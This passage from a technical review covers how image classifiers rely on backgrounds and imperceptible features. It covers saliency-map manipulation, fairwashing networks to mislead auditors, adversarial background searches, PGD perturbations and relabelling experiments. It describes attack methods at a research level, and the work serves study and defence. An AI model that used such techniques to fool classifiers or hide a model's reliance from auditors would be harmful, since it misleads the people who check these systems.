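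Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. Even random noise of the same strength as the attacks replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels on average, although the overall shape of the maps changed little. An individual pixel's score is therefore weak evidence even when nobody has tampered with the picture.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They searched for a small change δ that minimises:

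‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the map, hᵗ the target map and g the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output the same, and γ sets the balance between them. The researchers attacked six methods, using 100 pictures for each, and the predicted class never changed. In one case, the map of an altered picture showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

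A small change to an image can alter its gradient map without changing the network's output. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface curves sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient in a new direction. Ghorbani and colleagues make a related point in defence of the methods. The gradient map is correct for both the original and the altered image, because the network's sensitivity to tiny changes really does differ between them. It is a mistake to read that sensitivity as a list of what the network relies on.

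Computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network largely restores the original map. Dombrowski and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the smoothing can still manipulate the map, but with much less success.

An auditor who chooses the test pictures is largely protected against altered pictures, but the developer may have altered the network. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that altering the network can produce almost any saliency map. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and a network's answers to them fix its slopes (how its output changes as pixels change) only in the directions that lead from one realistic photograph to another. A developer can choose the other slopes freely, which changes the map without changing those answers. In principle, a skin-cancer classifier could rely on rulers,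 score exactly as before on every test set and still produce maps that highlight the lesion.

A developer would find it harder to fake the result of a test that adds a ruler to the picture, like the one Winkler and colleagues ran with scale bars. If the edited picture looks like an ordinary photograph, the developer can hide the reliance only by changing the network's answer, which would remove the reliance in that case. Tests that mask most of the picture offer less protection, because masked pictures are also unlike photographs and a developer could presumably train the network to respond to them in a reassuring way. Training methods that penalise a network for highlighting the wrong pixels carry a similar risk, because the network's map might change while the network still relies on the cue.

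### Whether sensible-looking maps hide overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues distrust explanation methods whose results are supposed to match what people expect. They argue that if a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation will look meaningless, so one that looks sensible will mislead. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that networks rely on such pixels when given a whole photograph.

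Saliency maps can outline an object even when the network hasn't learned to recognise it. The best example is Guided Backpropagation, which draws clear outlines even for a network with random weights. Evaluations can also favour maps that highlight the object. Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM partly by how well it located the object, and its error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the input gradient. By that standard, a method that correctly showed a network using the background would score worse. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection, giving the example of a network that recognised a butterfly partly by the leaf beneath it.

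Grad-CAM can't show the kind of evidence that Carter and colleagues found, because it reduces each block of 16 by 16 pixels to one number. A few dozen scattered pixels would become a smooth patch or disappear. Grad-CAM can still highlight larger areas outside the object. It helped Neuhaus and colleagues find the bird feeders, and a heat map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the tag. Such methods are most likely to miss cues that people can't interpret, and much less likely to miss cues that people can see but consider irrelevant.

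In the experiments with the blurred background, noisy gradient maps were no better than clear ones at revealing the cue, so looking rough doesn't make a map more faithful. Smoothing makes maps neater and harder to manipulate, but strictly speaking, the resulting map describes a smoothed copy of the network rather than the network itself.

Carter and colleagues don't report a direct test of their argument, but the planted cues suggest one. Researchers could add a faint pattern of scattered dots to one class, confirm that the network relies on it, and see which methods highlight the dots. If the input gradient highlighted the dots while Grad-CAM highlighted the object, Carter and colleagues would be right about Grad-CAM. If both highlighted the object, then even the input gradient, which isn't biased toward sensible-looking maps, could hide overinterpretation.

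## Image backgrounds as evidence and as a way to attack

Researchers can test whether a network relies on the background by replacing the background and leaving the object unchanged. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset for this purpose, ImageNet-9, which researchers still use in 2026. Replacing the background can also be an attack, because someone who controls the background can sometimes control the network's answer.

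### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

ImageNet-9 combines 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Every image comes with a rectangle marking the object's location. Xiao and colleagues either remove the whole rectangle, which takes some background with it, or use GrabCut, a program that estimates the object's outline. They checked the test images by hand and discarded those with a badly cut object or a second animal left in the background.

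From the original images they made seven variants:

| Variant | What the image shows | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Background, with a black rectangle over the object | Background, plus the size and position of the rectangle |
| Only-BG-T | Background, with copies of it covering the object | Background, with fewer traces of the rectangle |
| No-FG | Background, with a black silhouette of the object | Background, plus the object's outline |
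| Only-FG | Object on black | Object |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from another image of its class | Object with a helpful background |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | Object with an uninformative background |
| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | Object with a misleading background |

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on each of the three background-only variants. On the original images, these networks got between 42% and 49% right, where guessing would give 11%. On test images of the kind they had trained on, they got 54% right for the black rectangles, 50% for the copied backgrounds and 71% for the silhouettes. The silhouette score is high because a bird-shaped hole reveals that the object was a bird, which is another case of label leakage through the mask. The rectangles leak a little too. A network trained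 only on objects against black got 23% to 24% right on the two variants that remove the rectangle, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the visible size of the removed area.

Backgrounds therefore predict the class fairly well, even allowing for some leakage. Networks trained on ordinary images also respond to backgrounds. A ResNet-50 that was never trained on background-only images classified 43.6% of the Only-BG-T images correctly.

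### The background gap

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. These are the figures for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on IN-9L, a set of ImageNet images from the nine classes that is about four times the size of ImageNet-9:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |
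| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

For the first network, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. Subtracting the Mixed-Rand score from the original 96.2% would give 19.9 points, but most of that loss is unrelated to the background's class. Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves rough edges and odd combinations, and accuracy falls by 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the right class. Both Mixed variants contain these flaws, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels out their effect.

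The gap was 6 to 14 points for the five ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for the five trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues looked for a reason but left the question open, because training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points and adding training images made no noticeable difference. Training on random backgrounds, however, removed nearly all of the gap.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a network is more accurate when the background is wrong. The two ResNet-50s score almost the same on Mixed-Rand, and the one trained on ImageNet has the smaller gap because a matching background improves its accuracy less. The Mixed-Rand score is therefore useful alongside the gap when choosing a network for unfamiliar surroundings.

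Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 images needs the background to classify about 35% of them. They count an image if the network gets the original right but gets the same object wrong on a random background. This method may overstate how often the network needs the background. The network's accuracy falls from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% when the background comes from another image of the same class (Mixed-Same) and 53.6% when it comes from a random class (Mixed-Rand), so more than a third of the overall drop occurs even with a background of the right class. Most random backgrounds also come from a wrong class, so they may mislead the network as well as remove useful information. In unaltered images, only about 3% of the network's answers were errors that seemed to come from a misleading background.

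The gap is an average, so it doesn't show how a network's response to any one image changes. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examined these changes in 72 networks, using pairs of images that showed the same object on a matching and a random background. Each pair started as one blurred image, from which both versions were gradually revealed. In some pairs, the networks reacted differently to the half-revealed images but almost identically to the finished ones. Revealing the images patch by patch, instead of fading them in, increased the total reaction by nearly 80%. The part that agreed with the final difference hardly changed, while the part from pairs with no real final difference more than quadrupled. A strong reaction to a partly hidden image is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the background in a complete one.

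### Searching for the worst background

Random backgrounds measure what happens on average. To find the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the network ignore the object:

1. They cut the object out of its image and kept it unchanged.
2. They pasted it onto a background from another class, for example a dog onto the background of an insect photograph.
3. They ran the network and counted a success only if it named the background's class. If the network called the dog a fish, the attack had failed.
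4. They repeated this with other backgrounds and calculated how often each one succeeded.

For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background caused a misclassification, and some backgrounds worked against many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, though most insect backgrounds succeeded much less often. For 66.55% of non-insect objects, at least one insect background caused this error.

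The 87.5% figure is for an attacker who can make a great many attempts at each object. The test set has 450 images per class, so an attacker who tried every background from the other eight classes would have 3,600 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of one in 1,700 per attempt would be enough to reach 87.5%. The 52% figure is more worrying in practice, because an attacker could prepare that one background in advance and use it for any object, with about an even chance of success.

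Both figures come from digital cut-outs, which are harder to recognise than objects in real scenes. The same ResNet-50 already gets 10% of the images wrong on Mixed-Same, compared with less than 4% of the originals. An attacker who put a real object in front of a printed backdrop would not have the cut-outs' rough edges to help fool the model, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test people either. They infer that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet images. They are probably right, since someone who can clearly see a dog is unlikely to call it an insect because there are leaves behind it. They also point out that people do use context when an object is blurred or distorted, so the fault in a classifier is letting context override a clearly visible object.

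### Optimised and generated backgrounds

An attacker can also cause errors in some classes by adding random noise to the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tested this on photographs of loggerhead turtles. A ResNet-50's accuracy, originally 96.9%, fell by 73.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 35.4 points for an EfficientNet-B7, 30.8 for a vision transformer, and 53.8 for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The paper uses the loggerhead as an example of a class with a known background cue, so accuracy on other classes may fall much less.

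Deliberate changes to a background can be far less visible. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes an attack that uses a small network to draw a box around the object. The attack then repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the box in the direction that most increases Inception v3's error, keeping every change small. The right class dropped out of Inception v3's ten best guesses for all nine test images. Nine images are too few to estimate the success rate. The boxes were also imperfect, so the attack altered some pixels on the objects.

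*ObjectCompose* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a program that generates images by gradually removing noise, to create a new background around the object. The model starts from a numerical version of a text description and a grid of random numbers. The attack generates an image, measures the classifier's error, and adjusts both inputs to increase that error. Several rounds of this produce a background that looks like a generated scene but is designed to mislead the classifier. Adjusting both inputs worked better than adjusting either one alone.

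*Attack Anything* (2024) targets object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The attack trains a pattern that fills the whole area around the objects, leaving their own pixels unchanged, until the detector treats the objects as part of the background. The pattern is universal, meaning it isn't made for one particular image, and it can be trained against several detectors at once.

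These attacks are weaker evidence than the ImageNet-9 background swaps of how much classifiers rely on ordinary backgrounds. A pattern optimised against a network may exploit weaknesses that no natural background would trigger. It can also affect how the network processes the object, because filters in later layers combine information from large areas of the image.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

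Photographs of real animals in different places avoid the problems of pasting. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each location therefore barely changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the scene. They trained an Inception v3 network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

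| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled at new locations. Each location had its own mix of species, so a network can learn that one camera mostly photographs coyotes and another mostly bobcats, which doesn't help anywhere else. Cropping the images to the animal cut the increase from 22 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that the wider background causes much of the problem. Even with cropped images, the error more than doubled. A crop still contains some background, and the locations also differ in lighting, camera type and the angle at which animals pass.

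The evidence in Beery and colleagues' work comes from the camera-trap experiment, and researchers still use its images to test how well models perform in new regions, as in *WildIng* (2026). Other papers often cite the work for its cows, which were only an illustration based on three photographs labelled by a commercial service. The service recognised a cow in an alpine pasture but didn't name the cows in two beach scenes.

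In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, another test with real photographs. They collected photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with one version of CLIP, which compares each photograph with captions such as "A photo of ice bear" and picks the closest match. They kept the 45 animal classes for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. In each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the "common" group and the one with the lowest became the "counter" group. CLIP recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass, and 87.76% of vultures in the sky but 41.84% of those in trees.

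The researchers chose the groups using one network's mistakes, so the test exaggerates that network's weakness. Its accuracy fell by 30.2 points between the groups, while two networks with the same architecture but different training data lost 23.5 and 24.2 points. Choosing the groups this way also makes it hard to compare CLIP with networks trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet lost 13.6 points and a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 lost 19.1, but the researchers had looked for backgrounds that confuse CLIP. Using an ImageNet network to choose the groups might have reversed the result. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids this bias by placing all 33 classes on the same set of edited backgrounds.

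The photographs in the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden, while a bird in flight has its wings spread. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much these differences matter by cutting out the animals, placing them on grey and enlarging them. A CLIP model's drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The method partly relies on the correct label to pick out the animal, but the drop was almost the same without that help, at 8.8 points.

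So the background accounts for less than half of the original drop, and the rest probably comes from animals that are harder to recognise in the counter photographs. Even this may overestimate the background's share, because enlarging a distant animal makes it easier to recognise whatever the background. A weaker test used a variant of CLIP that receives the animal's outline but can still use the background, and the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

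### Whether better models still resist background changes

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller background gaps, although they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Both findings still broadly hold, but newer networks remain far from immune. CounterAnimal shows the trend most clearly:

| Network | Training data | Common | Counter | Drop |
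|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

The three CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, are listed from smallest to largest, and the drop halves from the first to the last. Adding more data helped much less than using a larger model. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, a fifth the size of LAION-2B, had a drop of 20.9 points, less than a point larger than the same model trained on LAION-2B. Filtering the data carefully worked better than adding more, as the DataComp model shows.

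The improvement is large in percentage points, but part of it comes from better networks making fewer mistakes of every kind. In relative terms, AlexNet's error rate rises by about 50% between the two groups, ConvNeXt-L's by about 70% and the largest CLIP model's by about 85%, so by this measure the better networks are no less sensitive to the change. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with a measure that adjusts for differences in ordinary accuracy, so size probably brings some benefit.

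Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, provide the broadest recent comparison. They tested 35 convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP on about 954,000 images, each with an object pasted onto one of 260 backgrounds. They wanted to know whether accuracy falls gradually as the background becomes less suitable. To measure suitability, they used the last layer of a classifier, which has a list of weights for each class. Their distance between class i, which the background came from, and class j, the pasted object, is:

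D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

Here u_i and u_j are the two lists of weights. The distance is small when a classifier uses similar features to identify both classes. Bersch and colleagues rescaled and averaged the distances from ten classifiers, then ranked all the classes for each background.

Every network did worse as the distance grew. From the nearest 25 classes to the farthest 25, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5. Differences between individual backgrounds and cut-outs explained part of this drop, but 9.9 points remained after the researchers controlled for them and for the object's size and position. Mismatched edges made almost no difference. The decline is an average across 260 backgrounds, and for 76 of them, mostly scenes with human-made surroundings, accuracy tended to rise with distance.

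The steady decline also depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues measured it by the similarity of photographs, or by the classes' positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy, accuracy first fell and then rose. When they used distances derived from three networks outside the original ten, accuracy still fell by 12.0 points. The result therefore applies to mismatches that classifiers detect, which may not be the ones a person would find strange.

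These results support the 2020 trend only loosely. Six ResNet and EfficientNet models lost an average of 17.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a group of 21 that included ConvNeXt, CLIP and BEiT (a family of vision transformers). Both averages exclude the models used in defining the distance. But the groups mix old and new networks, and the lines for individual networks have similar slopes.

The other half of the 2020 finding is clearer. BEiT and ConvNeXt were the best at naming the object from the background alone, and across all 35 networks, the top five guesses included the right class for up to about 40% of the backgrounds. Some of this success may come from the program that filled the hole left by the object. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because one might have learned, for example, to put an insect on a flower. However, Bersch and colleagues inspected each filled background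 and rejected those with visible remains of the object.

To study how a mismatched background leads a vision transformer to the wrong answer, they also applied the final classifier to each patch separately. In some errors, many patches still pointed to the right object. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's five best guesses. A rule that switched to the second guess when its patches were closer together raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. But in most of the extra errors at larger distances, no patch showed much sign of the object.

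Training on captions doesn't stop models from relying on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified linear version of CLIP with one object feature and one background feature. They proved that if the background is a strong enough signal and almost always matches the caption, the model gets at least about half of the images where it doesn't match wrong. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which each class usually had a certain background colour. CLIP's training method made the models no more robust than ordinary training with labels did.

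*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) offers a simple account of how the background affects models such as CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, and that list is close to the sum of one list for the object and one for the background. If o and b are those two lists and t is the list for a caption, the match between image and caption is roughly:

t · (o + b) = t · o + t · b

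The background adds t · b to each caption's score, regardless of the object. If this amount is much larger for "seagull" than for "crow", the model can mislabel a crow on a beach even though it represents the crow correctly.

Larger CLIP models still do better. *From What to How* (2025) tested them partly on misleading photographs identified by Neuhaus and colleagues, and found that larger versions were better at telling these from real examples of the class. On ImageNet-9, Rubinstein and colleagues report that CLIP classified 91.9% of the Mixed-Rand images correctly with a ViT-L/14 and 81.1% with a ResNet-50. They don't give the Mixed-Same scores, but since no score can exceed 100%, the larger model's background gap is at most 8.1 points.

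A network's accuracy on ordinary images is still an unreliable guide to how much it relies on backgrounds. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), several image encoders trained on captions had similar accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy fell by different amounts when the ImageNet-9 backgrounds changed. Reliance on backgrounds can also depend on how a model classifies. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator and picks the class whose description best helps the generator reconstruct the image. According to *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), the accuracy of one such classifier fell from 91.4% to 76.8% on one kind of adversarial background and 72.4% on another, while a CLIP model lost only about 2 points. The diffusion classifier made larger reconstruction errors on the background than on the object, so the background may have had more influence on its choice.

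There is much less evidence about models that can converse about an image. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5, asking them to choose from 20 labels. Their accuracy fell by 8.3 and 10.0 points on the counter photographs. Most CLIP models dropped more, but these two models recognised fewer than half of the animals even on common backgrounds, so they had less accuracy to lose. The CLIP scores given for comparison are also identical to those from the test with 1,000 labels, so they may not be comparable with the scores of these two models.

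## Attacks with small perturbations, patches and added objects

Swapping the background changes a large, visible part of a picture. An attacker can also change every pixel too slightly for anyone to notice, or add one small object to the scene. Researchers have trained networks on pictures with the invisible changes, producing some of the best evidence that image datasets contain predictive patterns people can't see.

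### How tiny changes add up

An attack of this kind turns an image x into x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. To keep δ inconspicuous, researchers require its norm, a measure of its overall size, to stay below a small number ε. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (1,024 pixels with three colour values each), which usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Two norms are common:

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no number may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, each can move by up to eight steps.
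- ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε = 0.5, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each number by about 2.3 steps.

A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. It computes a score w · x + b, with one weight in w for each number in the image. To raise the score as much as possible under the first limit, the attacker moves each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁.

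Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 8/255. Each change moves the score by 0.0016, but 3,072 of them together move it by 4.8. If the score is a logit, that can raise it from −2.2 to 2.6, and the confidence from 10% to 93%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the logit by about 0.09, because most of its effects cancel out. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack.

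Deep networks aren't linear, but their gradients predict the effect of small changes well enough for an attack. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image slightly in the direction that most favours the class the attacker wants. If the total change exceeds the limit, the program moves the image back within it. It then computes a new gradient and repeats. PGD needs the network's gradients, so an attacker without them can run it on a similar network and hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

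### Useful features that a small change can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as a malfunction, caused for instance by overfitting or by the large number of pixels.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature can have these properties:

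- It is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0. E stands for the average over the dataset, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where the minimum is over all the perturbations the attacker may use. The feature still tends to agree with the label after the worst of them.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful and the worst perturbations make it disagree with the label on average.

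For a linear feature f(x) = w · x, the worst perturbation under the first norm lowers y · f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁. If a feature has ρ = 0.9 and the absolute values of its weights sum to 5, an attack with ε = 8/255 lowers the average of y · f(x) from 0.9 to 0.74, and the feature is robust. If they sum to 50, the same attack lowers the average to −0.67, so the feature now points to the wrong class. Faint patterns vary little from one picture to the next, so a feature that measures one needs large weights to reach a variance of 1 and is therefore likely to be non-robust.

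A spurious feature can be robust. For example, grass predicts "cow" although it isn't part of the cow, and an imperceptible change to the image can't turn the grass into sand. Conversely, a non-robust feature can help predict the label, and training does not discourage a classifier from using it.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every picture seems to have the wrong label:

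1. They trained an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. They picked a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sends one class to the same other class, such as cat to deer.
3. They perturbed the picture slightly until the network put it in the target class.
4. They gave the perturbed picture the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on the ordinary, unaltered test set with the true labels.

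They did this with CIFAR-10 and with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the third row, the new network got 43.7% of ordinary test pictures right after training on the fixed-target pictures, where guessing would give 10%. A person who learned from the same pictures would see cats labelled "deer" and get every ordinary test picture wrong. The perturbations towards "deer" must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of deer, and the network learned it even though the visible animal predicted the label equally well during training.

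The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues avoids the main weakness of the retraining test by Carter and colleagues. Carter and colleagues trained and tested their networks on image remnants that a search had selected, so the selection itself could reveal the label. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed only the training images, so a code for the label hidden in the perturbations could not help the network classify the unperturbed test images.

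The relabelling experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network uses non-robust features when it classifies an ordinary picture. To make the network choose the target class despite the visible object, PGD may add that class's faint patterns at more than their natural strength, which would make the patterns easier to learn.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-target version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless, but perturbing a picture towards "cat" also raises the feature a little, so it becomes weakly correlated with the new label. Goh trained a classifier on the random-target pictures using only ten robust linear features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. With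 fixed targets, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the leak can't explain the 43.7%.

Another objection, from Eric Wallace in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, was that the new network might just be copying the old one, whose answers supplied the labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original group replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be recovering the old one's weights. It could be recovering the old one's features, which is what the group had claimed. A copy that learned only useless features would do badly on ordinary pictures.

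### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by changing the direction of each PGD step. His program attacks one ResNet18 while consulting ten others, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Each step moves the image in the direction

−(∇L(f, x, t) + average of ∇L(fᵢ, x, y))

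Here L is the loss, f the network under attack, t the target class, fᵢ one of the ten other networks and y the true class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the others on the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets and a limit of ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255:

| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
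| Attack fools a newly trained ResNet18 | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on relabelled pictures gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the label that the fixed rule assigned to the visible object | 40.4% | 75.9% |

When trained on pictures with Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have, and picked up no other rule from the perturbations. This also counts against the copying objection. The labels on these pictures matched the old network's answers almost as well as those on the ordinary ones did, yet training on them didn't reproduce the old network's abilities.

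Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that repairing every malfunction would still leave the attacks that exploit useful features. They add that networks trained on their own fixed-target pictures follow the invisible features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD show the opposite under this limit (23.7% for invisible features against 40.4% for visible ones). Under the ‖δ‖₂ limit, the networks followed the invisible features more (33.2% against 27.3%), so the preference seems to depend on the attack.

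Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, which he considers empty because every dataset has such features under it. To show that a network can be fragile without any fragile pattern in the data, he made a dataset of images that are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He then trained a ResNet18 until it had memorised 10,000 of these images, including the wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 changed the network's predictions on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

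Nakkiran points out that, given the relabelling result, an attacker who can slightly perturb every training picture doesn't need to change the labels. If the attacker perturbs each CIFAR-10 picture towards the next class and leaves the correct label in place, then by the symmetry of the experiment the network should learn to give the wrong, shifted answer 43.7% of the time, for example "bird" for a cat.

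### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original experiment and obtained accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. They then measured how often PGD produces each kind of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the original and target classes. A result near 1 means that the perturbation changed the output about as much as replacing the picture with one of the target class would. A result near 0 means that the output barely changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

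For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a result below 0.10 was:

| Limit on each change | Share below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks therefore mostly exploit bugs, and stronger ones almost always manipulate features that the copies share. Attacks that exploit bugs are also easier to disrupt by altering the picture. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or change of colour, 95% of ordinary attacks at 16/255 still produced the target class, but 86% of the pictures perturbed by Nakkiran's method went back to their original class.

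The measure assumes that copies trained from different random starts learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this won't hold everywhere. The overinterpretation experiments by Carter and colleagues also cast doubt on it, because a second ResNet18 misclassified most of the first one's remnants. If each copy learns some real patterns that the others miss, an attack on those patterns would count as a bug, so the shares of bugs may be too high.

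### Whether non-robust features are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under more than one way of training. They used another construction from the original study, in which a program alters an unrelated picture until a network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a chosen picture. The altered picture then receives the chosen picture's label. With an ordinary network, the altered picture still looks like the unrelated one and contains mainly non-robust features, but with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, it visibly resembles the chosen picture.

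Li and colleagues trained networks on both sets in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used pictures without labels, one by matching altered versions of the same picture, one by reconstructing hidden patches and one by removing noise. For these three, they then trained a simple linear classifier on top of the network. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary pictures and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, it was 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

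The comparison disadvantages non-robust features more than it appears to. In the robust set, the visible object matches the label, but in the non-robust set it is unrelated to the label. A method that learns without labels will mostly learn to describe that unrelated object, because it fills the picture, and nothing in its training leads it to record the faint pattern on top. The low ratios show that these patterns are hard to find without labels, but the classifiers at risk of overinterpreting are ordinary ones, which are trained with labels.

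It is also unclear whether all non-robust features are meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If an attacker fools a classifier by slightly changing its response to whiskers, the classifier is fragile but isn't overinterpreting. *Feature Averaging* (2025) offers a related explanation. It proves that training a simple network with one hidden layer blends separate features into an average that is easy to attack, even though a robust solution exists. Training with more detailed labels made the network more robust.

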